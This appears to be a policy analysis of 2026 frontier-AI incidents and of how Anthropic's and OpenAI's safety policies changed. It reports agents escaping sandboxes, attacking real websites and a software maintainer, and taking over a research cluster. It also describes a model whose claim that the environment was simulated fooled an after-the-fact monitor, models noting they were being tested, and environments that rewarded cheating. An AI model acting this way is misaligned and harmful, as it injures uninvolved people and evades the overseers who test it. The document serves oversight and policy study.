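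The revised explanation is more credible because it was less convenient for Anthropic, which could have kept blaming a misconfigured network. It also affects which precautions make sense. Anthropic still thought the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. But when it tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, one type, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic considered the most worrying. The model's insistence that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behavior reliably. Monitoring can therefore replace some of what a sealed sandbox does, but reading a model's reasoning after the fact is not enough on its own.

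Anthropic's handling of its training environments is a better example of normalization than its network mistake. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by the spring it was producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged environments that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the summer's incidents. The safeguard seems to have weakened under the pace of development. Anthropic began correcting the problem in April, before it knew of any of the incidents. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month and took more than 10 percent of them out of use until staff had fixed them.

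Anthropic also paused some training after the incidents. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of the work had resumed by August 31. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second major laboratory to reveal such a pause. Meta also disclosed that its models had accessed real organizations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

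### Realism against isolation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access in a July test, which it ran without the usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had not agreed to take part. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute reported on August 4 that the model had not escaped its sandbox and that no real-world harm had resulted.

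In August, developers and testers had to decide whether to keep running such tests online. The main argument for controlled internet access is that customers use agents online, and a test in an artificial network may miss what a model would do there. The problem grows as models get better at recognizing tests. When the institute replayed its scenario for a study published in October, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often stated that they were being tested. Anthropic had the same problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, but the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. That result doesn't show how they would behave on the real internet.

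The argument for isolation is that a cybersecurity test deliberately asks a model to attack something, often thousands of times, with its safeguards switched off. If the model misjudges its target even once in 20,000 runs, a stranger is harmed for the sake of a realistic test. The institute's own replay suggests that better instructions may not be enough, because telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unconnected person did not lower the rate of attacks.

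On July 30 Anthropic asked for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. Its August 31 guidance for outside testers mostly favored isolation. Cybersecurity tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should check this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, and tell the model what it must not do rather than what it supposedly cannot do. Anthropic allowed for online tests if it and the tester could reliably detect and stop a model that went outside its assigned targets. OpenAI, whose agents had broken out of a supposedly sealed sandbox, concentrated on stronger isolation.

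Everyone who took a position had something at stake. A developer that tests only offline may underestimate its model and so release it sooner with weaker safeguards, but one that tests online risks a lawsuit. Outside evaluators need developers' permission to work with unreleased models, so they have reason to accept whatever conditions the developers prefer. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by one partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the problem lay in the supply chain for evaluations. That is partly right but understates Anthropic's responsibility, since the company had not checked the connection either. AISI had no product to sell, but it had its own online test to defend. The owners of the websites and software that the models attacked had the most to lose, and they had no part in designing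 the tests.

### The September breach and the second pause

OpenAI's new controls held for about a month, as far as its disclosures show. On September 20, an agent that should have had no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that this was the first such breach OpenAI had disclosed since announcing the controls on August 18.

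Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, well inside the 30-minute target. The automatic shutdown then failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Under the August rule for serious alerts, staff should have paused it within 30 minutes of the alert unless they could show that nothing was wrong. Still, OpenAI had gone from an eleven-day delay in July to a 15-minute one, and the agent had reached a chatbot rather than another company's servers.

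OpenAI disclosed the breach on September 25 and paused training of its most advanced models again. Micah Carroll, who leads part of the company's safety preparation, said that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped", meaning that OpenAI was not running them at all. The company said that before resuming, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own system again to look for others.

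Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connected the pause to a different disclosure made the same day, that OpenAI was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. OpenAI's conditions for resuming training concern the September 20 breach, so Kahn's explanation is probably closer to the company's reasoning. But the government incidents would have made it harder to carry on as normal.

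Transluce, an independent research group, also reported incidents that OpenAI had not announced. It said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, and that one may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had confirmed neither claim. On September 16, OpenAI had published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary set of rules for disclosing such behavior, along with six reports. The incident record depended heavily on what companies chose to reveal, as it had with gene splicing in company laboratories in the 1970s, although AI agents at least leave traces on other people's computers.

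### Which restrictions lasted

Anthropic imposed its strictest limit in October, after behavior it considered much milder than the summer's attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server without permission or got around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and said the practical effects had been minimal.

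Anthropic nonetheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). In August the company had still allowed exceptions in cybersecurity tests. The October decision covered a much wider range of work, which makes sense because the new cases showed that a model could overstep without being told to attack anything.

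Europa Press reported in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) that the evaluations would stay offline until Anthropic could guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic might never meet that condition literally, because no developer can guarantee how a model will behave in every situation. In practice it will have to decide how much evidence is enough, and it has made such decisions quickly before, as when it released Fable 5 in June.

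OpenAI kept its tighter standards after the first pause ended. The company shelved one version of Astra in September because of poor safety test results, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The release does not show when OpenAI restarted the paused training, since the company could have trained much of that model earlier.

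None of these restrictions took the companies' products offline. Customers could still have Claude or ChatGPT browse the web, with safeguards that the test versions lacked. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. Still, the companies brought isolation back where it made research somewhat slower and less realistic, but not where it would have lost them customers.

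### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much they cost. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. The company also moved staff to security and alignment work. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, before the July incidents, so that move should not be counted as part of its response to them. The effort also largely overlooked evaluations.

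OpenAI said that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, a job that once took ten days would take twelve. Over a year of continuous work, monitoring would take up about 61 days, more than four times the length of the first pause. This estimate is too high, because OpenAI does not monitor all its computing and the overhead varies from job to job. eWeek reported that a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, so it will presumably come out of profits or research.

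Both companies paused without waiting for their rivals, which the simple two-firm race model would not predict. But the pauses were short, and some of the danger was to the companies themselves. OpenAI's agents had taken control of one of its research clusters, and another attack on an outside company would have brought more lawsuits and pressure from Congress. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that neither company was stopping and both preferred to talk about "pacing", the word used in the open letter that many of their employees had signed. OpenAI told reporters in September that it expected to have to pause again. President Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

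A pause is public, and a company that ends one too early may have to explain itself after the next breach. Monitoring is easier to cut back quietly. OpenAI could monitor fewer jobs, or use a cheaper and less careful monitor, without outsiders being able to tell, and it would save money as long as nothing went wrong.

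## Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, so it was no longer keeping a promise when it paused some of its training five months later.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The policy tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, which resemble P1 to P4. ASL-1 was for harmless systems such as chess programs, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to operate on their own. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it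 knew more about what such models could do.

Each level required safeguards against both misuse by customers and theft of the model weights. For ASL-3, Anthropic planned to screen requests and answers automatically in real time, with slower checks afterwards and exemptions for vetted users. Employees would need a colleague's approval to access the weights, and Anthropic would plant fake weights to bait intruders.

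Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Covering training made the promise much stronger than one that covered only release. A company that had promised only to delay release could have kept building such models, which can be stolen even if they are never released.

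The pledge had exceptions from the start, so it was less absolute than its best-known sentence. In the 2023 version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and that it would consult governments first. In October 2024, 16 months before it dropped the pledge, Anthropic added a broader exception, similar to one that OpenAI adopted the following year. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could also approve stopgap safeguards if these gave the same assurance as the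 required ones.

### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy by July 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as current in December. The table is based mainly on the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A dash means no major change.

| Version | Thresholds | Security | Pause | Outside review | A nearby release |
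|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, Oct. 15, 2024 | Added one for AI research; turned the one for autonomy into a prompt for more tests | Set goals instead of listing detailed measures | Kept, with the exception for rivals | Outside experts to give input on assessments | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later |
| 2.1, Mar. 31, 2025 | Added one for help to state weapons programs; split AI research in two | More detail for the new thresholds | Kept | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 weeks earlier |
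| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | – | ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Kept | – | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later |
| 3.0, Feb. 24, 2026 | Rewritten | Higher levels became advice to the industry | Replaced by promises that depend on rivals | Required for some risk reports | Claude Opus 4.6, same month |
| 3.1, Apr. 2, 2026 | Clarified AI research | – | Stated that Anthropic may pause anyway | – | Claude Mythos Preview, 5 days later |
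| 3.2, Apr. 29, 2026 | – | – | – | Company's trust can demand a review and must approve reviewers | Mythos Preview, 3 weeks earlier |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Redefined novel biological and chemical weapons | – | – | – | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 14 days later |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Redefined AI research | – | – | Reviewers can divide a report between them | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 4 weeks earlier |

Releases are so frequent that almost any revision would fall near one, so the content of the changes is more informative than their dates. Version 3.2 gave real power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, while other revisions made a rule easier to satisfy.

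In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version of its safety policy extended the deadline to six months. The old policy had called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in a model's effective scale. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and the new version dropped the sixfold figure. The company said that the short deadline had made teams test often rather than well, and that nobody could yet estimate such a margin with confidence. Both explanations are plausible, but the company had missed two standards and then changed both to fit what it was doing. NASA's reviewers had done much the same with the shuttle's joints, though NASA did not tell the public.

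Anthropic changed its policy twice in 2025, shortly before it first had to apply ASL-3. In version 2.1, seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. Then, eight days before the release, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological threat at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is relevant to the precaution, but it would have been better to make it before the company was about to be held to the wider standard.

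The later threshold changes are harder to classify because Anthropic raised the level of ability required but lowered the level of harm. Version 3.0 set the threshold for novel weapons at a model that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In version 3.3, the model had to substitute for scarce experts, perhaps hundreds worldwide, but the damage only had to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

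### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, separated what the company would do from what it thought the whole industry should do. For each dangerous ability, a table lists Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for all developers. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's own plans differ most from its recommendations for the industry at the threshold where AI can do AI research, which could speed up every other danger. Anthropic committed itself to work on making such AI safe, but recommended that developers give evidence that it is safe. For its own models, it planned to fund ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for trouble, assess the models' goals systematically, and get better at finding jailbreaks.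 For the industry, it recommended that each developer make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it, and that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

The company added three things in return.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company grades itself on, but they are "not hard commitments". Anthropic said it would try not to weaken a goal merely because it could not meet it. It met at least one of these nonbinding goals early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had until January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the outsiders it rewards for finding them, and it finished in October 2026.

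Anthropic must produce a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models and whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

Outside reviewers must examine any report that covers a "highly capable" model (one past the AI research threshold) and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish their comments. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on companies like it. In February Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running trials.

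Anthropic later narrowed one of the internal checks. Under version 3.0, all staff with ordinary clearance would see the full report, which the company cited as a protection against excessive cuts to the public report. Version 3.4 guarantees the full text to only 200 employees. Anthropic said it was growing and that some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely. Version 3.4 also requires the company to disclose when it has cut something from the public report, as it had already done in the previous report.

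### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 contains the promises that replaced the pledge. They cover three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
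| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it might delay for about three months and then be free to continue, even if it had not contained the risk. The second is like a promise to delay only if a rival verifiably does, except that it requires good evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80 percent chance of getting convincing evidence about each, the promise would apply only about 41 percent of the time.

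Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The race models predict the most danger in that situation, and it is also the one Anthropic said it was preparing for. The promises also bind Anthropic only when it is confident that a situation they cover applies, and it acknowledged in the appendix that it would often lack the information to tell.

Readers asked whether Anthropic had given up pausing altogether. In April the company clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company is, and noted that this had also been true under version 3.0. The current text adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

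### The argument over the withdrawal

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite, and they are not equally strong.

The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were released before the trials ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but an uncertain crossing would not persuade them. This is a good reason to doubt that thresholds can build a consensus, but a weaker reason for a company to release itself from its own promise. In May 2025 Anthropic had responded to the same kind of doubt by adopting the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

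Anthropic also argued that no single company could provide the strongest safeguards. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that the highest of its five security levels, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, was "currently not possible". The problem is real, but the example concerns a higher level of security than Anthropic recommends to the industry, which is at most roughly RAND's fourth level for every threshold in version 3.0.

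Anthropic's third reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Governments could have solved the problem by binding every developer, but Anthropic said that federal action had been slow and that politics had moved toward competitiveness and growth.

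Critics replied that Anthropic and its staff had presented the policy as binding. The company called it a commitment in successive versions. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft it, published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*, which argued that such policies were a more workable route to a pause than a general call for one. Anyone who took a job at Anthropic, or decided not to press for a law, because of the pledge had relied on a promise that the company later withdrew unilaterally. The competition that Anthropic faced in 2026 was also foreseeable when it made the pledge. The pledge was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold even when stopping was expensive, but Anthropic withdrew it over the possible expense of stopping.

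Anthropic's defenders can answer that withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply, but it said it had rejected this option because it would defeat the policy's purpose. It changed the text before reaching those levels, explained why, and kept the old versions online. The pledge had also done some good by then. Anthropic says the pledge forced it to build the ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

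The defense is sound on the question of honesty, but it does not help anyone who wanted the pause itself. It also leaves the new promises open to being changed in the same way, since the board can rewrite them after consulting the trust.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases the larger case on what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says this works best if Anthropic is the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that if Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, spreading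 them does little to make up for accelerating everyone, and that a company can set an example from second place.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

The new policy had its first serious test within nine months. By then the AI research threshold required the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. Yearly gains multiply, so in Anthropic's example, where developers normally achieve a ninefold gain in effective scale each year, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain in one year.

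In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI tools doubling the pace of progress would not cross the threshold if a decline in other sources of progress had halved it. Progress would then continue at its normal pace, with AI accounting for half of it, whereas Anthropic meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. The distinction is reasonable, but the company made it on July 8, a week before the date that its next Risk Report covered.

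That report, published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the research section with access to a fuller version. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In the ninefold example, that factor would produce a gain of about 76-fold, against a threshold of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

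On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement. Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, particularly as Anthropic had admitted in an earlier draft of the filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it happened. But Anthropic had not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

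Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would have required security able to stop state-backed theft of the model weights, and Anthropic had committed not to train such models without the required safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic had to carry out its own plans and, if it cut important information from its next Risk Report, submit it to outside review. Neither promise to delay seems to have applied. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were "rarely more than a few months apart", so a clear lead was doubtful, and OpenAI's repeated breaches made it hard to argue that every competitor had its risks under control.

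On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving more than 100 employees from model building to safety and security, having already moved dozens, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

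This was more than many observers had expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow down alone, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which had raised $81 billion. Nolan reported that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. This suggests that investors did not see a six-week pause as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

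The delay did not persuade critics. Several safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, some because they thought it was pushing the industry toward self-improving AI, and more than 100 protesters had gathered at its headquarters on the day of the debut. Anthropic's 2023 pledge had tied a pause to a safety standard written in advance, but in 2026 the company chose the length of the delay itself and would decide in January whether it had done enough.

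### Learning or erosion

By most of the five questions, the change to the pledge looks like erosion. The new evidence that came before it was about weak tests, slow governments and expensive safeguards, not a smaller hazard. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had said that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an existing AI research threshold. Some of the new evidence was relevant to the precaution, since no company should promise security that it cannot build. But a company that cannot build the security can still refrain from training the model, and the pledge was meant to ensure that Anthropic would.

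The people who decided whether to change the pledge had a stake in the outcome. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The approaching threshold may explain the date of the change, because keeping the pledge was about to become costly. No particular product launch seems to explain it.

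Anthropic wrote that "a collective action problem" had driven the change, so the change, as Anthropic described it, was erosion by the definition used here. Dropping the pledge may still have been right if a lone pause would have handed the lead to less careful companies. The November delay also shows that a company can slow down without a pledge.

Risk Reports and outside reviews, which replaced the pledge, make it harder for Anthropic to hide how dangerous its models are. METR's review shows that these measures can work, because METR publicly challenged the company's account on an important point. But METR had no power to stop the training, and since February Anthropic had no longer promised to stop it.

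## OpenAI's safety thresholds and the clause about rivals

OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so in its 2018 charter it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This promise was in one way bolder than Anthropic's pledge to pause, because keeping it could have meant helping a competitor win. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

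In the 2013 race model, a team that would gladly lose to a careful rival has no reason to skimp on safety. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was careful and likely to succeed, and it had a motive to answer no to both questions. The clause also applied only to a rival that was ahead, which is hard to establish when the leading companies are a few months apart.

OpenAI has never announced invoking the clause, though its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles left out the promise. The charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so it is unclear whether the promise still stands. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently written that the answer to the "ring of power" was to share the technology broadly so that nobody held the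 ring. Helping one rival to finish first makes less sense on that view, which is also convenient for a company that sells the technology.

### What each level barred in 2023

The charter had no tests or thresholds. OpenAI introduced them in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own policy. The framework covers four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, both before and after adding safeguards.

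OpenAI could not release a model that still rated high with its safeguards on, but could continue developing it. If the model still rated critical with safeguards, OpenAI also had to stop developing it, except to make it safer. OpenAI had to tighten security against theft for any model that rated high without safeguards. It could release even a model with critical abilities if the safeguards brought its rating down to medium, and restricting the model to trusted customers might count as a safeguard.

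The company planned to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled, have outsiders audit the results, and hold safety drills at least once a year. A Safety Advisory Group of employees would make recommendations, but the chief executive or a deputy would make the decisions and could do so without consulting the group. The board could reverse them.

### What changed in April 2025

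The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrowed the list of dangers. OpenAI would now track only abilities that met several tests, including that they could plausibly cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It moved some abilities to a list of research topics, which have no thresholds of their own.

| Category | Examples of critical ability in 2023 | April 2025 |
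|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in all software without human help | Kept, but "many" well-defended critical systems are enough |
| Weapons | Letting anyone make a known weapon, or helping an expert make a highly dangerous new one | Help with known biological or chemical weapons is now High; nuclear and radiological weapons moved to research |
| Persuasion | Convincing almost anyone to act against their own interest | Removed |
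| Autonomy | Surviving and copying itself, stealing its own weights, or doing AI research alone | AI self-improvement has its own category; survival and copying moved to research |

A model that reaches the High level now needs security controls during development and, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not specified these safeguards.

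OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm and, in the company's view, needed solutions from society as a whole. The company had not found that the hazard was smaller. It still banned using its products for political manipulation and investigated misuse. Fortune (2025) reported critics' objection that testing for this danger had gone from mandatory to voluntary, and noted research showing that chatbots can be highly persuasive. The need for wider solutions is a poor reason to stop requiring tests, since it calls for doing more than testing.

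The change to OpenAI's autonomy threshold may matter more. In 2023 OpenAI would have rated a model critical if it could steal its own weights past the company's existing security, and would have had to stop development unless safeguards lowered the rating. In 2025 it removed that threshold, saying its understanding of such dangers was too immature to set one. Fifteen months later its agents broke out of a test sandbox, though they are not known to have taken any weights.

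Other changes did less harm or made the rules stricter. OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, saying they played no part in how it ran the framework. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that these levels had helped people think about how far models had progressed. Removing them mainly took away information, since a ban on releasing anything above medium is the same as a ban on releasing anything high. The new cybersecurity threshold was easier to reach, because a model could meet it without being able to defeat all software, so OpenAI was more likely to have to act in 2026.

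The company also replaced its yearly drills with continuous attacks on its own systems, and it would now arrange outside testing if it thought a model warranted it and testers were available. The framework remained voluntary. OpenAI (2026) later published a separate document for regulators.

### The clause about rivals

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards in response to a less careful competitor. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement, mentions only rivals that release such a system, but the framework also covers one that a rival has merely developed. Three conditions apply:

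1. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
3. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The third condition is weak by itself. If a rival's safeguards stopped 20 percent of harmful requests and OpenAI's stopped 95 percent, OpenAI could drop to 21 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The first condition is the main limit, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

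The clause covers safeguards against both misuse and dangers from the model itself, but the case for it is reasonable only for misuse. If criminals can already download an unguarded model that does what they want, blocking them from an equally capable one achieves little and inconveniences honest users. A rival's badly controlled agent, however, does not make it any safer for OpenAI to run one, because each can cause damage independently.

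OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, since it would have had to announce doing so and has not. At least one possible occasion arose in July 2026, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 despite the model's weak safeguards against hacking. OpenAI has not said whether it would rate that model High, and in August it tightened its own safeguards.

Rivals can also affect a decision without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight it gave this risk. A shared standard would reduce the need for both provisions, and in September 2026 OpenAI said it would push for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

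### Less time for testing

Competition may have shortened OpenAI's safety testing before it changed any threshold. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its final safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a reasoning model then about to launch, whereas testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023.

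OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It replied to criticism of its o3 testing that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it was confident in its methods. OpenAI made a similar case in its 2025 framework, published the day before o3 came out, saying that more frequent releases need tests that can keep up. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) linked the greater reliance on automation to faster product development.

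The testing times are not strictly comparable. GPT-4 was a less familiar kind of system, and the figure for o3 describes some testers' access rather than all of OpenAI's testing. The accounts also came largely from unnamed people. Even so, a drop from six months to less than a week is too large to dismiss. Automated testing works well for dangers that somebody already knows how to measure, because a computer can run thousands of known tests overnight, but it is worse at finding unexpected ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

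### Astra reaches the Critical level

By mid-2025, OpenAI's safety commitments appeared to have weakened, with fewer categories, quicker tests and an exception for rivals. The events of 2026 fit this pattern less well. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concluded the night before it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model.

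Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the resulting slowdown as required by the framework, which was partly true. The framework requires OpenAI to begin work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but the duty to halt applies only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra had reached it. OpenAI nevertheless paused all Astra work that did not meet its new security controls, let the rest continue, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. If Astra was already Critical, the framework could be read strictly as requiring all work to stop until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the new controls were that standard.

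OpenAI was writing the standard as it went along. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way. The 2023 version included an example in which staff forecast a Critical cyber model six months ahead, stopped its training until safeguards were in place, and had an outside auditor confirm that the safeguards worked. The actual warning came from a few days of tests on a model that already existed.

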